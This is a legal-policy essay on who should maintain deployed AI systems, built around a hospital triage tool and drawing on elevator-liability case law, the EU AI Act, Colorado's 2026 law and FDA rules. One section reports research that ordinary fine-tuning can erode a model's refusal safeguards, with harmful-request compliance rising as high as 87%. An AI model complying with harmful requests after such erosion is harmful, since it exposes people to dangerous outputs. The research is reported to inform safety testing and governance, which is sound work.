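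The jury awarded Rogers $80,000 against all three. An intermediate court then dismissed her claim against Otis, which left the owner and manager to pay the award. New York's highest court reinstated the judgment against Otis in 1973 and made Otis reimburse the owner and manager in full.

In *Rogers v. Dorchester Associates*, Breitel (1973) wrote for the court that a state housing statute gave the owner and manager a "nondelegable" duty to maintain the elevator. They could hire a company to do the work, but they remained liable to Rogers if it did the work badly, "no matter how extensively they delegated". Courts had interpreted the statute as meant partly to ensure that an injured person could always seek compensation from the owner.

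Otis was liable to Rogers as well. Nobody had direct evidence of a careless act, but the jury could infer negligence because Otis had exclusive control of the maintenance and the door had malfunctioned before. Among the companies, Otis bore the whole loss, because the owner and manager had left all the upkeep to it and had no actual knowledge of the defect. Otis relied on a clause excluding "consequential damages", but Breitel held that the clause did not help, since another statute prevents maintenance contractors from exempting themselves from liability for their own negligence.

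The arrangement is attractive for AI because a patient harmed by the triage tool could claim against C, which she can identify. C could then recover from B if B had taken on the upkeep and neglected it, and they could argue about logs and versions without involving her.

Even under a non-delegable duty, an owner's liability for an accident depends on notice of the defect. That notice may be "constructive", meaning that the owner ought to have known of the defect. *Camaj v. East 52nd Partners*, a later decision reproduced by Cetient, applied the same condition to another apartment building. If courts treated hospitals this way, C would gain little by not looking, because it arguably ought to have known about a pattern that had run through its own waiting lists for months.

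Maintenance contractors can also change over time. In *Karian v G & L Realty, LLC*, a New York court would not infer negligence from a maintenance company's exclusive control of the elevator, because the company's contract had ended nearly a month before the accident, though the building still had an owner. A model's suppliers can likewise lose a contract or go out of business while the hospital continues to treat patients.

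Other New York decisions give less support to the idea that the duty stays with the owner. In a case summarised in the New York Appellate Digest's *Elevator maintenance company did not displace the building owner's and manager's duty* (2019), the contractor was not liable because it had not taken over the whole job. Freeman (2021) reports the opposite situation in *The elevator company, by contract, had complete responsibility for elevator maintenance*, where a court held that the owner and manager were entitled to dismissal because the contractor had taken over everything. That is in tension with *Rogers*, where complete delegation did not protect the owner. A legislature that wanted hospitals to keep the duty regardless of their contracts would do well to say so in the statute.

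### What Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires

The EU has adopted part of the deployer view. In the amended text from Osborne Clarke, Article 26 requires the deployer of a high-risk system to follow the provider's instructions and to appoint competent, trained people with the authority to oversee the system. To the extent that the deployer controls the input data, it must also keep that data relevant and representative enough for the system's purpose. C might therefore have to check whether a new letter template still suits B's tool.

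C would have to monitor the tool and pass relevant information to B. If C had reason to think that the tool, even when used as instructed, might endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it would have to suspend use and tell B and the authorities without undue delay. After a serious incident, it would have to inform B immediately and then the authorities. It would have to keep the tool's automatic logs for at least six months, "to the extent such logs are under their control".

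These duties cover monitoring, reporting and stopping, but C would not have to repair anything. An elevator owner must get the defect fixed before the elevator runs again, and can hire someone to do it. If B did nothing about a dangerous fault, C could do little except leave the tool switched off.

The monitoring duty has a weak point, because C monitors "on the basis of the instructions for use", which B writes. If B told C to watch only for crashes and missing grades, C could follow the instructions faithfully and never compare the grades of older and younger patients. The duty to keep logs is similarly weak, since D may hold most of them.

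Human oversight may also weaken over time. A nurse who has agreed with the tool 500 times is unlikely to read the next letter as carefully as the first. Reed and colleagues see a clear risk that people will eventually rubber-stamp an AI's suggestions, and they expect the organisation to counter it with training and better procedures.

None of these duties applies before December 2027.

### Colorado's law

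Colorado will bind deployers sooner. Its governor signed Senate Bill 26-189 on 14 May 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that it replaces a 2024 law that never took effect and whose enforcement a federal court had blocked in April. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that a legal challenge by the AI company x.AI could delay the new law.

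The state published interim draft rules in October and kept the January date. Crenshaw (2026) complains in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, submitted for the US Chamber of Commerce, that businesses have only a statement that the attorney general will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while they adjust. That statement does not bind the attorney general later.

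The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers automated tools that materially influence decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and health care. Suppose an employer uses such a tool to rank applicants and rejects one of them. Within 30 days, the employer must describe the decision and the tool's role in plain language, and explain how to ask for details such as the tool's name and version number. The applicant can have incorrect personal data corrected. Where commercially reasonable, the employer must also offer a review by a trained person who can overturn the decision and does not default to the tool's output. The employer must keep compliance records for three years.

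Hospital C might escape some of this. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, points to special accommodations for health organisations under federal privacy law and for medical devices that the FDA regulates. California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day but cover fewer cases. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026), they apply only to businesses above certain thresholds and to tools that make significant decisions without human involvement, whereas Colorado's law applies to organisations of any size, including nonprofits.

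Colorado's law requires little maintenance. Scace observes that the 2024 law required users of AI to take steps against algorithmic discrimination, while its replacement is mainly about notice. The sections on deployers' records, disclosures and reviews do not require the employer to check whether the tool still works, or to stop using it if it doesn't. A reviewer can correct an individual rejection, and a run of successful appeals might alert an attentive employer to a fault. But a rejected applicant can't see how the tool treated everyone else, and many people never appeal.

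As Holland & Knight note, the law does prevent one way of shifting the cost, by voiding contract clauses that would indemnify a party for its own discriminatory acts in using these tools. This is compatible with *Rogers*, where the owner recovered its money because the negligence was Otis's.

### A machine the owner cannot open

It is fair to make an elevator's owner responsible for upkeep largely because the owner can hire someone to do it. A mechanic can open the controller and replace a worn part. An owner who is unhappy with the mechanic can hire another, and Colorado's rules make switching easier. Under the Colorado Division of Oil and Public Safety's *Conveyance Maintenance Control Program Guidance* (2015), a departing contractor must leave the wiring diagrams, special test procedures and five years of maintenance records at the building. Acceptance test results must stay there permanently.

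Hospital C's power to hire an expert is much less useful than a building owner's. The model runs on D's servers, so an engineer hired by C could send it letters and study the grades but could not examine or change its parameters. If C and B stopped working together, B would not leave diagrams that another firm could use to keep maintaining the tool, unless the contract required it.

The model may also change without C knowing. A DeepSeek customer could have tested "deepseek-chat" carefully and soon afterwards been using another model under the same name. An elevator stays much the same from one visit to the next, and its owner would notice a crew replacing the motor. Britain's rule that an elevator must be examined again after substantial changes works because somebody at the building knows about the changes.

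Colorado's AI law offers a partial remedy. A developer must notify deployers of any "material update", including changes to parameters or default settings that are likely to affect the tool's performance in its intended use. But the notice need only come "within a reasonable time", so it might arrive after the update. And the duty covers only tools that someone marketed, configured, sold or licensed for such decisions, so A, which sells a general-purpose model, might owe no notice.

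*Rogers* might not help C recover from B. Otis had agreed to keep the elevators in safe condition for a fee, and the court relied on that agreement when it made Otis pay. If B sold C access to a tool but promised nothing about upkeep, C could owe a duty to its patients and have nobody to reimburse it.

Elevator faults are also easier to notice. Any tenant can complain about a door that hits people, but a patient whose letter the tool graded too low doesn't know what grade it should have had. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that AI agents widen the existing information gaps between model suppliers and deployers, and that relying on suppliers to disclose what they know doesn't adequately address them.

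### What a deployer can still do

Defenders of the deployer view can reasonably reply that C does not need to inspect the model's internals to find out that it is failing patients. C can compare the grades with patients' later outcomes, by age group if necessary, though hospitals differ in their capacity to do this.

It can also keep 200 old letters with agreed grades and run them through the tool every month. If the tool normally gets 180 right, a drop to 176 could easily be chance, because the tool can grade the same letter differently each time. A drop to 160 would suggest that something had changed, even if nobody had announced it. Old letters can't reveal a change in the patients, so C would need to follow outcomes too.

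British law on hired equipment fits C's position better than the law on building owners. A firm that hires out a crane usually arranges the thorough examination itself. But according to HSE's *Machinery*, the user is legally responsible and should check at the outset that there is a current report. Even a user that knows little about cranes and needs one for only a week can refuse to use one that has no report.

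C could likewise refuse a triage tool unless the supplier provided recent test results on older patients and promised to let C test each update before switching to it. Unlike a crane, the tool could change through an update soon after being tested, so C would need the promise as well as the test results.

A large health system can probably get such terms, but a small clinic may have to choose between accepting the standard contract and continuing to sort letters by hand. A hospital that has already adopted the tool can return to sorting by hand only if it has kept enough staff who know how to grade the letters. If it has let them go to save money, it can no longer stop using the tool at once, and one of the best arguments for the deployer view no longer applies.

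## The view that whoever modifies the model takes on the duty

Firm B fits awkwardly into both views so far because it neither trained the original model nor treats patients. But it did turn a general-purpose model into one that ranks referral letters, and the modifier view bases Firm B's duties on that change. On this view, a company that changes a product enough has made a new product and owes whatever the maker of that new product would owe.

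This view determines who counts as the maker but adds no tasks to that role. If B is the maker, B must monitor and repair the tool much as a device manufacturer would, even if nobody changes it again. B would therefore still have to respond if the tool got worse because the population of hospital C's district had aged.

### A changed product and a new maker

The view appeals largely because the company that changes a model knows what it changed. B chose the letters it trained on and the grades it treated as correct, and A has seen neither. A's test results describe the model before B changed it, and A cannot foresee what thousands of other firms will do to their copies. If A stayed responsible for every copy, it would have good reason to forbid changes.

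Aviation regulators already follow this reasoning. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) describes how a company that wants to fit fuel-saving winglets to a certified aircraft must first obtain a supplemental type certificate and test how the winglets affect the performance and safety of the whole aircraft. Minor changes receive less scrutiny, while an extensive redesign may need a new type certificate. Under a similar rule, B would have to show that its tool grades letters well and check how the fine-tuning had changed the rest of the model's behaviour.

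EU product law contains a general version of the rule, which the AI Act borrows. The Commission's "Blue Guide" to that law treats a product as new if a change makes it more hazardous and alters its original performance, purpose or type in a way not foreseen in the first risk assessment. According to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), the guide counts software updates and repairs as maintenance if they do not affect the product's compliance with the law.

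### Three ways to become the provider

The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, sets out three ways a deployer, distributor or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with all the provider's duties. Sorting referrals is assumed for now to be a high-risk use.

A company becomes the provider if it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market. If hospital C passed B's tool to neighbouring clinics under its own brand, C would be the provider, although a contract could allocate the duties differently.

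It also becomes the provider if it makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system that remains high-risk afterwards. C might do this by retraining B's tool to grade psychiatric referrals, a use B had never assessed.

Finally, a company becomes the provider if it gives a system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. C's staff could do this by setting up an ordinary office chatbot to rank letters, without changing any parameters. Schnurr's example is a company that builds a tool for filtering job applicants on top of a general-purpose system. Schnurr notes that the new purpose triggers the duty, regardless of any technical change.

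Article 25 has a separate rule for AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. The product's manufacturer is the provider if the AI goes on sale with the product under the manufacturer's name, or enters service under that name later.

### What the original provider still owes

When one of the three triggers applies, the original provider stops being the provider "of that specific AI system". If C retrained its copy of the triage tool, B would presumably remain the provider of the copies at other hospitals.

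B would still have to help C. The original Act already required close cooperation, including necessary information and reasonable technical access. The July 2026 amendments specify that this cooperation includes documentation sufficient to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted technical access for purposes such as testing and validation.

The failure modes are probably the most valuable item for maintenance. If B knew that its tool tended to miss information at the end of long letters, it would have to tell C. Article 25 does not specify whether B must also pass on a weakness it discovers two years later. C could argue that B must, because the help is meant for meeting the provider's obligations, which include monitoring the system throughout its life.

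The original provider does not owe this cooperation or these documents if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. Draft Commission guidance gives providers another reason to rule out high-risk use. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that the draft treats a system as intended for high-risk uses if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not exclude those uses. A company selling a general chatbot can therefore avoid both burdens by excluding high-risk uses. A hospital that uses the chatbot for triage anyway takes on the provider's duties and has no right to help under this rule.

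Schnurr points out that nobody has settled what form the exclusion must take, or whether the seller must back it up with technical barriers. It is also unclear whether the exclusion frees a supplier from the Act's separate requirement for written supply agreements. The Act does not appear to require a company that modifies a system to tell the original provider, so B might still believe it was responsible for C's copy, or not know that C needed its help.

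Article 25 is among the postponed rules, so it will not bind anyone before December 2027.

### Schnurr's hiring system

Before a high-risk system goes on sale, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. A later change is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan for it in that assessment, and the change either affects the system's compliance or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

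Schnurr tests this definition on a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer's HR department later uses it to judge existing employees for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos. Schnurr thinks these changes would probably be a substantial modification, which would make the retailer the provider.

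The paper then considers smaller changes but does not settle any of them. Suppose the retailer leaves the system unchanged but uses it for every job it advertises. The purpose is still recruitment, but the system now affects applicants for jobs that nobody tested it on. Schnurr asks for guidance on how far a purpose can grow within one category before the growth counts.

Or suppose HR periodically retrains the system on the latest twelve months of applications. This may change the system's accuracy across demographic groups, even though it looks like ordinary upkeep. For systems that keep learning after release, the Act exempts changes that the provider planned and documented in the initial assessment. Retraining that took accuracy outside the planned limits could still count as a substantial change.

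HR might instead use controls the vendor supplied to adjust the scoring weights and lower the cut-off for the shortlist. The code and training data stay the same, but different people get interviews. It would be odd for the vendor to claim it had not foreseen that customers would use these controls, though it may not have assessed every setting they allow.

In the last variant, the vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer version, and this significantly affects the system's accuracy. The retailer has changed nothing. If the swap is substantial, the vendor needs a new assessment and remains the provider. The modifier view is sensible here, since the retailer may not know about the swap.

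Whether a customer who modifies a model takes on the vendor's duties depends largely on how broad the vendor's first assessment was. If the vendor planned for customers to retrain the model or set new cut-offs, it keeps the duties when they do so; otherwise, those changes might make the customer the provider. Schnurr describes the breadth of the assessment as a strategic choice for vendors, and customers would do well to read the assessment before they change the settings.

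Schnurr wants routine updates to stay outside the rule, so that companies are not afraid to improve their systems. The paper is part of a series by the think tank CERRE that received support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. CERRE says these companies bear no responsibility for the contents. The companies would benefit from a narrow reading of "substantial", but the argument has merit regardless of their involvement.

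Another of Schnurr's examples is harder for the modifier view. A hospital uses one AI system to score patients' risk before surgery and another to raise the alarm if they deteriorate on the ward. The ward system sets its alarm thresholds using the surgical scores. The first vendor recalibrates its system under a plan it declared in advance, which makes the scores more accurate for elderly patients. Although no company has modified the ward system, it may now work less well, because its maker tested it with the old scores.

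### Servicing and remanufacturing

The FDA makes a similar distinction between servicing and remanufacturing medical devices, in guidance on its page *Remanufacturing of Medical Devices* (2024). Servicing is repair or routine maintenance that returns a device to the original manufacturer's safety and performance specifications and its original intended use. Remanufacturing is any act that "significantly changes" those specifications or that use. Minsk quotes both definitions in the trade magazine *24x7*.

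Remanufacturers of medical devices have the same obligations as the original manufacturer. StarFish Medical's *FDA Final Guidance on Remanufacturing of Medical Devices* lists registration, quality controls, updated labelling, reports of corrections and removals, and new authorisation if safety or performance changes significantly. These obligations don't apply to someone who only services a device.

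The distinction gives fairly natural results in the hospital case. If D restores an earlier version of the model after a bad update, D is servicing it. B remanufactures a general model by turning it into a triage tool. If C adds an instruction about frailty to restore the grades for older patients to the accuracy B promised, C has repaired the tool without becoming its maker.

This is an advantage over a rule based only on how much has changed. Under such a rule, a hospital might take over all of the provider's duties by fixing a dangerous fault, but would take over none by ignoring it. But the FDA's test works only if there is a specification to which the tool can be returned. If B never stated how accurate the tool should be for patients over 80, nobody can tell whether C has restored its performance or changed it.

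The FDA also relies on companies to classify their own work. Morgan Lewis' *FDA Clarifies Distinction Between Device Remanufacturing and Servicing in Final Guidance* (2024) points out that independent servicers need not register with the agency, so they do not face routine inspections. No inspector has to approve their work first, whereas a repair to a pressure vessel may need such approval. Servicers also lack the manufacturer's confidential design information and may be unable to tell whether a change is significant. The FDA warns that "unintentional remanufacturing" can occur when people service a device without adequate information, and advises manufacturers to include servicing instructions.

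### Whether ordinary fine-tuning weakens safeguards

Fine-tuners may have the same problem. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, and a firm that fine-tunes a model for another purpose can unintentionally weaken this behaviour. According to Williams and colleagues, researchers found in 2023 that this could happen even with harmless, commonly used datasets, both in open models and in models available only through an API. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, published in May 2026, cites several later papers that report the same effect with harmless data.

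The largest recent figure comes from *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026), which covered three audio models and four harmless datasets. The models complied with fewer than 10% of harmful requests before fine-tuning and as many as 87.12% afterwards. The researchers had deliberately selected the training examples behind that highest rate from the harmless data, so a firm using ordinary recordings should not expect such a large increase.

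The effect also seems to depend on the model. *DataShield* (2026) compares two models after standard fine-tuning on the same data. Phi-3-medium gave unsafe responses to 60.4% of the requests in one test and 77.5% in another, while Qwen3-4B did so for 31.1% and 38.0%. The models may have differed before fine-tuning, so these figures do not isolate its effect, but they suggest that a firm cannot rely on someone else's results with a different model.

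In the same comparison, screening the training data with an existing method called SEAL cut Phi-3-medium's unsafe responses to 33.2% and 41.5%. Dropping examples at random barely helped. Firms like B that fine-tune a model therefore have some control over the damage, which is a reason to give them the duty.

Medical models are closest to B's case. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared medical fine-tunes with the models they came from and found no significant overall safety benefit. Safety consistently improved in UltraMedical but got worse in Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe. Results for MedGemma varied with model size. The paper concludes that medical fine-tuning can preserve safety, but only with deliberate design.

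The exact percentages deserve some caution. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuned models can give incoherent answers to harmful requests and that automated judges grade such answers unreliably. Conclusions about fine-tuning can also change with the choice of safety test or judge. In addition, researchers choose which models to study, and an average from a sample chosen this way can't show what usually happens. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), for instance, examined nine models from one small Llama lineage and five from a Qwen lineage, and deliberately included some that their makers had built to be unsafe.

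Still, the experiments give B a strong reason to test its own version rather than rely on A's results. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a standard expectation that anyone who fine-tunes or redistributes a model must update or replace its safety document with new evaluations.

The experiments mostly measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, so they are less relevant to hospital C's waiting list. A tool that only reads referral letters may never receive such a request. B's tool could pass every one of these tests and still under-rate older patients, so B would also need to test for that.

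### The one-third rule for general-purpose models

Article 25 concerns AI systems, such as a finished triage tool. The EU has a different test for companies that modify general-purpose models. Under its July 2025 guidelines (European Commission, 2025), a company becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The "indicative criterion" is whether the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

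Suppose A trained its model on 12 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), using 6 × 10²⁴ calculations. The threshold is a third of that, or 2 × 10²⁴. B fine-tunes the model with one pass through 200,000 letters of about 500 tokens each, or 100 million tokens in total. For a model of a given size, the number of calculations is roughly proportional to the amount of text. B uses 1/120,000 as much text as A, so it needs about 5 × 10¹⁹ calculations. B would have to go through its letters 40,000 times to reach the threshold.

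If a company does not know and cannot estimate how much computing power went into the original model, the Commission substitutes a fixed figure. This is a third of 10²⁵ calculations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model.

This fallback can produce strange results. Suppose A's model has no systemic-risk classification and a law firm uses 10²³ calculations to adapt it. If A published its figure, the threshold would be 2 × 10²⁴, twenty times what the firm used, so the firm would not be a provider. If A kept the figure secret and the firm could not estimate it, the threshold would fall to about 3.3 × 10²², and the firm would be well over it.

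The European Commission chose a relative threshold to treat small and large models alike, since the same additional training needs more computing power on a larger model. It expected few modifications to reach the threshold at first. Its *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in "exceptional circumstances" and that the guidelines are not legally binding.

A company that crosses the threshold takes on duties limited to its modification. It must document what it changed, summarise its new training data and have a copyright policy for that data. It also takes on heavier duties, such as reporting serious incidents, only if the original model had systemic risk. For most models, then, a company that becomes the provider must do a good deal of paperwork but little of the maintenance that hospital C needs.

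Under the rule, the original developer cannot shed its duties by retraining the model. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), later training by the original provider is always part of the same model's lifecycle, however much computing power it uses.

It may be unclear who modified a model. If B fine-tunes through A's API, B supplies the letters for training, but A's servers change the parameters, and A may keep control of the resulting model. The Commission would decide such cases one by one and says that control over the parameters may be an important factor.

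In practice, B's modification would be far below the threshold. Another article by the law firm Orrick, *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), notes that the guidelines do not settle who is responsible for a modification below the threshold. It interprets them as implying that the original provider is, unless the modifier sells the model under its own name. A could then be responsible for documenting changes it doesn't know about, unless its contract requires B to report them.

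B can still be responsible as the provider of the triage tool, as a high-risk system. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* gives a similar example of a company that lightly fine-tunes a model for a chatbot sold under its own brand. The company is the provider of the chatbot, while the original developer remains the provider of the model.

### Whether compute is a sensible measure

The obvious objection to the one-third rule is that changes requiring little compute can be dangerous. Williams and colleagues note that a small amount of fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards. Such changes can also make a model much more capable. Williams and colleagues cite research by Davidson and colleagues, who found that most of the techniques they studied for improving a model after its main training raised test scores more than using five times the training compute would have. Many raised scores more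 than using twenty times the compute would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

If a change that uses 1% of the compute can have that much effect, a threshold of 33% will miss many important changes. But compute is fairly easy to measure, and a company can estimate it before starting work. Measuring the change in capability or safety is more informative but requires testing the finished model. Compute might therefore be a useful first filter, provided regulators can also consider other evidence.

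The Commission may not do so. Its guidelines call the threshold indicative, which leaves room for other evidence, but its FAQ describes the exceptional circumstances as "specifically" those in which a modification exceeds one third. A more recent FAQ from the AI Office may be more flexible. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the newer FAQ discusses how duties may shift with the level of modification and with operational control over the resulting system.

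Several modifications can also exceed the threshold of 2 × 10²⁴ calculations together, even if each is far below it. If a company modified A's model four times and used 6 × 10²³ calculations each time, the total would be 2.4 × 10²⁴. Orrick points out that the guidelines do not specify whether to add the rounds together, and advises companies to keep a running total.

The same thing can happen to a system's performance. Suppose B updates its triage tool six times, and each update makes it misjudge two more of hospital C's 200 test letters. Each loss could easily be chance, but the total drop from 180 correct letters to 168 is much harder to explain that way. C would see the full decline only if it compared each version with the one it originally accepted, not just with the previous one.

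Schnurr suggests checking periodically whether a series of minor updates has added up to a substantial modification. Schnurr acknowledges that this would create extra work, but a company that has kept its old test results could do much of it with little effort.

A company could also avoid the rule by stopping training just below the threshold or finding a method that needs less computing power. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, give a precedent from farming. When the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create crops with similar qualities that fell outside the rules. Yew and colleagues found little documentation of companies doing anything comparable under the AI Act, which was still new.

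A firm can fall below the threshold without bad motives. Writing detailed instructions for a model uses no training compute, and in Roberts's triage test such instructions greatly improved the weaker models. B might have built its whole product with instructions like these.

Choosing a different technique would not help B much under Article 25, because a new high-risk purpose counts whichever technique B uses. A company trying to avoid the article would do better to plan for as many changes as possible in its first assessment.

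### Three options for regulators

Williams and colleagues consider what policymakers in the EU and Britain should do about companies that modify models. They focus mainly on severe risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, but also discuss accidental harm.

Regulating modifiers directly would let a regulator act against a dangerous modification without waiting for the original developer, and responsible firms would know what to do. But there are many modifiers. The model-sharing site Hugging Face reportedly hosted more than 900,000 models by early 2025, many of them apparently altered versions of others. Heavy duties could drive small firms out of the market, and some modifiers know too little about the underlying model to find its risks.

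Policymakers could instead require the original developers to guard against dangerous modifications, for example by testing what fine-tuning can do to their models, vetting customers or restricting some kinds of training. The duty would then fall on fewer, richer companies, several of which already take some of these precautions. But developers cannot predict every modification, and they might respond by banning useful changes or monitoring their customers too closely. If the restrictions covered only a developer's main business, it could also set up a subsidiary to do the forbidden training.

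The lightest option is for governments to pass no new rules about modification, and instead issue voluntary guidance or clarify how existing law on compensation for harm applies. This would be cheap and would avoid regulating speculative dangers, but firms could ignore the guidance, and injured people might struggle to prove which company had been careless.

Williams and colleagues recommend starting with voluntary guidance. They also recommend that any regulation of the original developers include a duty to deal with risky modifications. They would wait for more evidence of harm before regulating modifiers directly, since they found verified cases "surprisingly scarce". Verified cases may be scarce partly because it is difficult to trace an injury to a particular modification.

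They also sketch possible direct rules, which would apply only to someone who modifies an already regulated model and either knowingly alters its safeguards in a significant way or has other reason to believe the change could create unacceptable risk. That person would have to register and show either that the risk was not unacceptable or that they had dealt with it.

This seems a better test than compute alone, because it would cover a dangerous change that takes little compute. But it depends heavily on what the modifier knows. A firm that weakened a model's safeguards by accident, and never tested for it, might fall outside the rules. B would probably fall outside them too, because it meant no harm and a tool that under-rates some referrals is far from the dangers that Williams and colleagues have in mind. C's patients would have to rely on Article 25 or device law to make B responsible.

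## The view that duties should be shared through contracts and liability law

A fourth view gives each maintenance task to whoever controls the relevant part of the system, because the developer, the deployer and the modifier could each maintain only part of hospital C's triage tool well. A warns about flaws in its model, B retrains the tool, D announces changes on its servers, and C compares the tool's grades with patients' outcomes. Contracts specify the details, and a company that neglects its part pays for the resulting harm.

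### The cheapest way to avoid the harm

The economic argument for sharing duties comes from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the cost of an accident should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented it at the lowest cost. With a deployed model, that party can differ from one fault to the next.

Suppose 300 hospitals use B's tool, which has two faults. One makes it overlook information at the end of long letters, which causes €5 million of harm a year across all the hospitals. B can fix this centrally for €600,000. Otherwise, each hospital must pay someone €10,000 a year to read the last page of every long letter, a total of €3 million a year. Either solution removes the problem.

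The other fault, which causes another €4 million of harm, arises when something changes locally, such as a letter template. Hospitals can prevent three quarters of this harm by checking a sample of grades every month. The checks cost €4,000 a year per hospital, or €1.2 million in total, and leave €1 million of harm. B could look for the same errors from its own office, but collecting and interpreting every hospital's records would cost €6 million, so B would spend less by letting the errors happen and paying for the harm.

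The table gives the cost of each arrangement in the first year, in millions of euros, including any harm that nobody prevents.

| Who has the duty | Overlooked text | Local changes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| B alone | 0.6 | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| The hospitals alone | 3.0 | 2.2 | 5.2 |
| B repairs and the hospitals check | 0.6 | 2.2 | 2.8 |

If bargaining were free, B might reach the cheapest arrangement even under a law that made it responsible for everything. It could pay each hospital €4,000 to do the checks. But B would have to negotiate 300 agreements and make sure the hospitals kept to them. And if B had to pay for every error, the hospitals would have less reason to check carefully.

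These figures are invented, and a court or regulator would rarely have real ones. The company that knows what a repair costs may also have reason to exaggerate the cost. The two tasks are also less separate than they appear in the table. B may not learn about the overlooked text until a hospital notices that the missed patients all had their worst symptoms recorded on the last page. Dividing the work saves money only if the companies tell one another what they find.

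### Control, foreseeability, benefit and capability

*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) allocates duties by four principles, which do not require precise cost estimates.

The principle of control makes A responsible for its training data and built-in safeguards, and C responsible for whether a nurse checks the grades. Foreseeability assigns a risk to whoever can reasonably anticipate it. A developer can expect that people will try to use a language model to write malware, while a hospital can expect its doctors to rely too heavily on a diagnostic tool. The principle of benefit is that those who profit from AI should help pay for its safety, so a bank that saves money through automated credit scoring should spend some of the savings on monitoring.

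Capability concerns skill, money and access. Teichmann would not expect a small firm that fine-tunes a model to do massive retraining to fix faults in the original. The firm might have to document the model's limits and test its own narrower use, while the original developer handles larger fixes such as retraining.

Teichmann also suggests settling disputes between a developer and a fine-tuner by asking who controls the part of the model that went wrong and can fix it. This works well when the principles all point to the same company. But in the older patients' case, C was best placed to foresee the problem, B is best placed to fix it, and A may profit most from the model. Teichmann does not rank the principles, so it seems too optimistic to conclude, as Teichmann does, that no company would have tasks it could not do and none could evade responsibility.

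The article's list of companies also omits hosts. The control principle would still make D responsible for lowering the model's numerical precision, but somebody would need to write that into a contract.

### Written agreements under Article 25(4)

Article 25(4) of the EU AI Act makes some of these contracts compulsory. The provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with any company that supplies an AI system, model, tool, service, component or process for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. The July 2026 text on the European Commission's page also lets the AI Office publish voluntary template contract terms that companies could use for free.

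The July amendments made breaches of this paragraph punishable. Officials in the European Parliament had provisionally agreed to this in March, according to *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* (Bertuzzi, 2026). Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Like the rest of Article 25, the paragraph does not apply yet.

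The law leaves most of the contract terms to the companies. The law firm DLA Piper's guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) advises them to assign responsibility for model updates, failure modes, logging, incident support and audit rights, among other things. For an insurance tool built on another company's model, the guide recommends asking who can explain the model and who controls the updates. Hospital C's lawyers could ask B the same questions.

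The agreements matter a great deal after an accident. Under Article 73, the provider must investigate a serious incident and cooperate with the authorities. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, points out that the article does not create an equivalent duty for the companies to cooperate with one another. If a patient died, B would have to investigate, but A and D would have to help B only as far as Article 25(4) required.

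Schnurr proposes that suppliers share information about serious incidents connected to their product, including those in other customers' systems, which could help customers find faults years sooner. For example, an insurance company that uses A's model to read claims might discover the problem with long documents well before any hospital does. If A told B, B could test for the same fault before it harmed more patients.

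Schnurr also distinguishes between information that a supplier sends unprompted ("push") and information that a provider requests ("pull"). Suppliers have to push notice of an update, because B cannot ask about a change it has not heard of. When B investigates a missed patient, it has to pull the information, because A and D do not know which letters it is trying to trace. B may need D's logs for this, and Schnurr notes that a provider typically has no access to the logs of a model it reaches through an API.

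It is less clear who should sign the agreements. If B buys access to A's model through D, B may have no contract with A. Read literally, Article 25(4) suggests that B needs an agreement with each supplier, but B may not know who they all are. If an AI agent calls a web service while it works, the service's owner may not know that the service has become part of a high-risk system.

Schnurr would therefore pass information through existing contracts, from A to D and from D to B. Suppliers would owe duties under Article 25(4) only if they had a direct contract with the provider concerning the high-risk system. They could also exclude high-risk uses in their terms, unless they had such a contract and knowingly accepted the use. This is practical, but if A sold only through hosts, it could owe B nothing under Article 25(4), and Schnurr acknowledges that the Act largely doesn't specify what A would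 have to tell D.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

C's patients have signed none of these contracts, so their protection comes from liability law, which is about to change in the EU. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December" until it was corrected in May.

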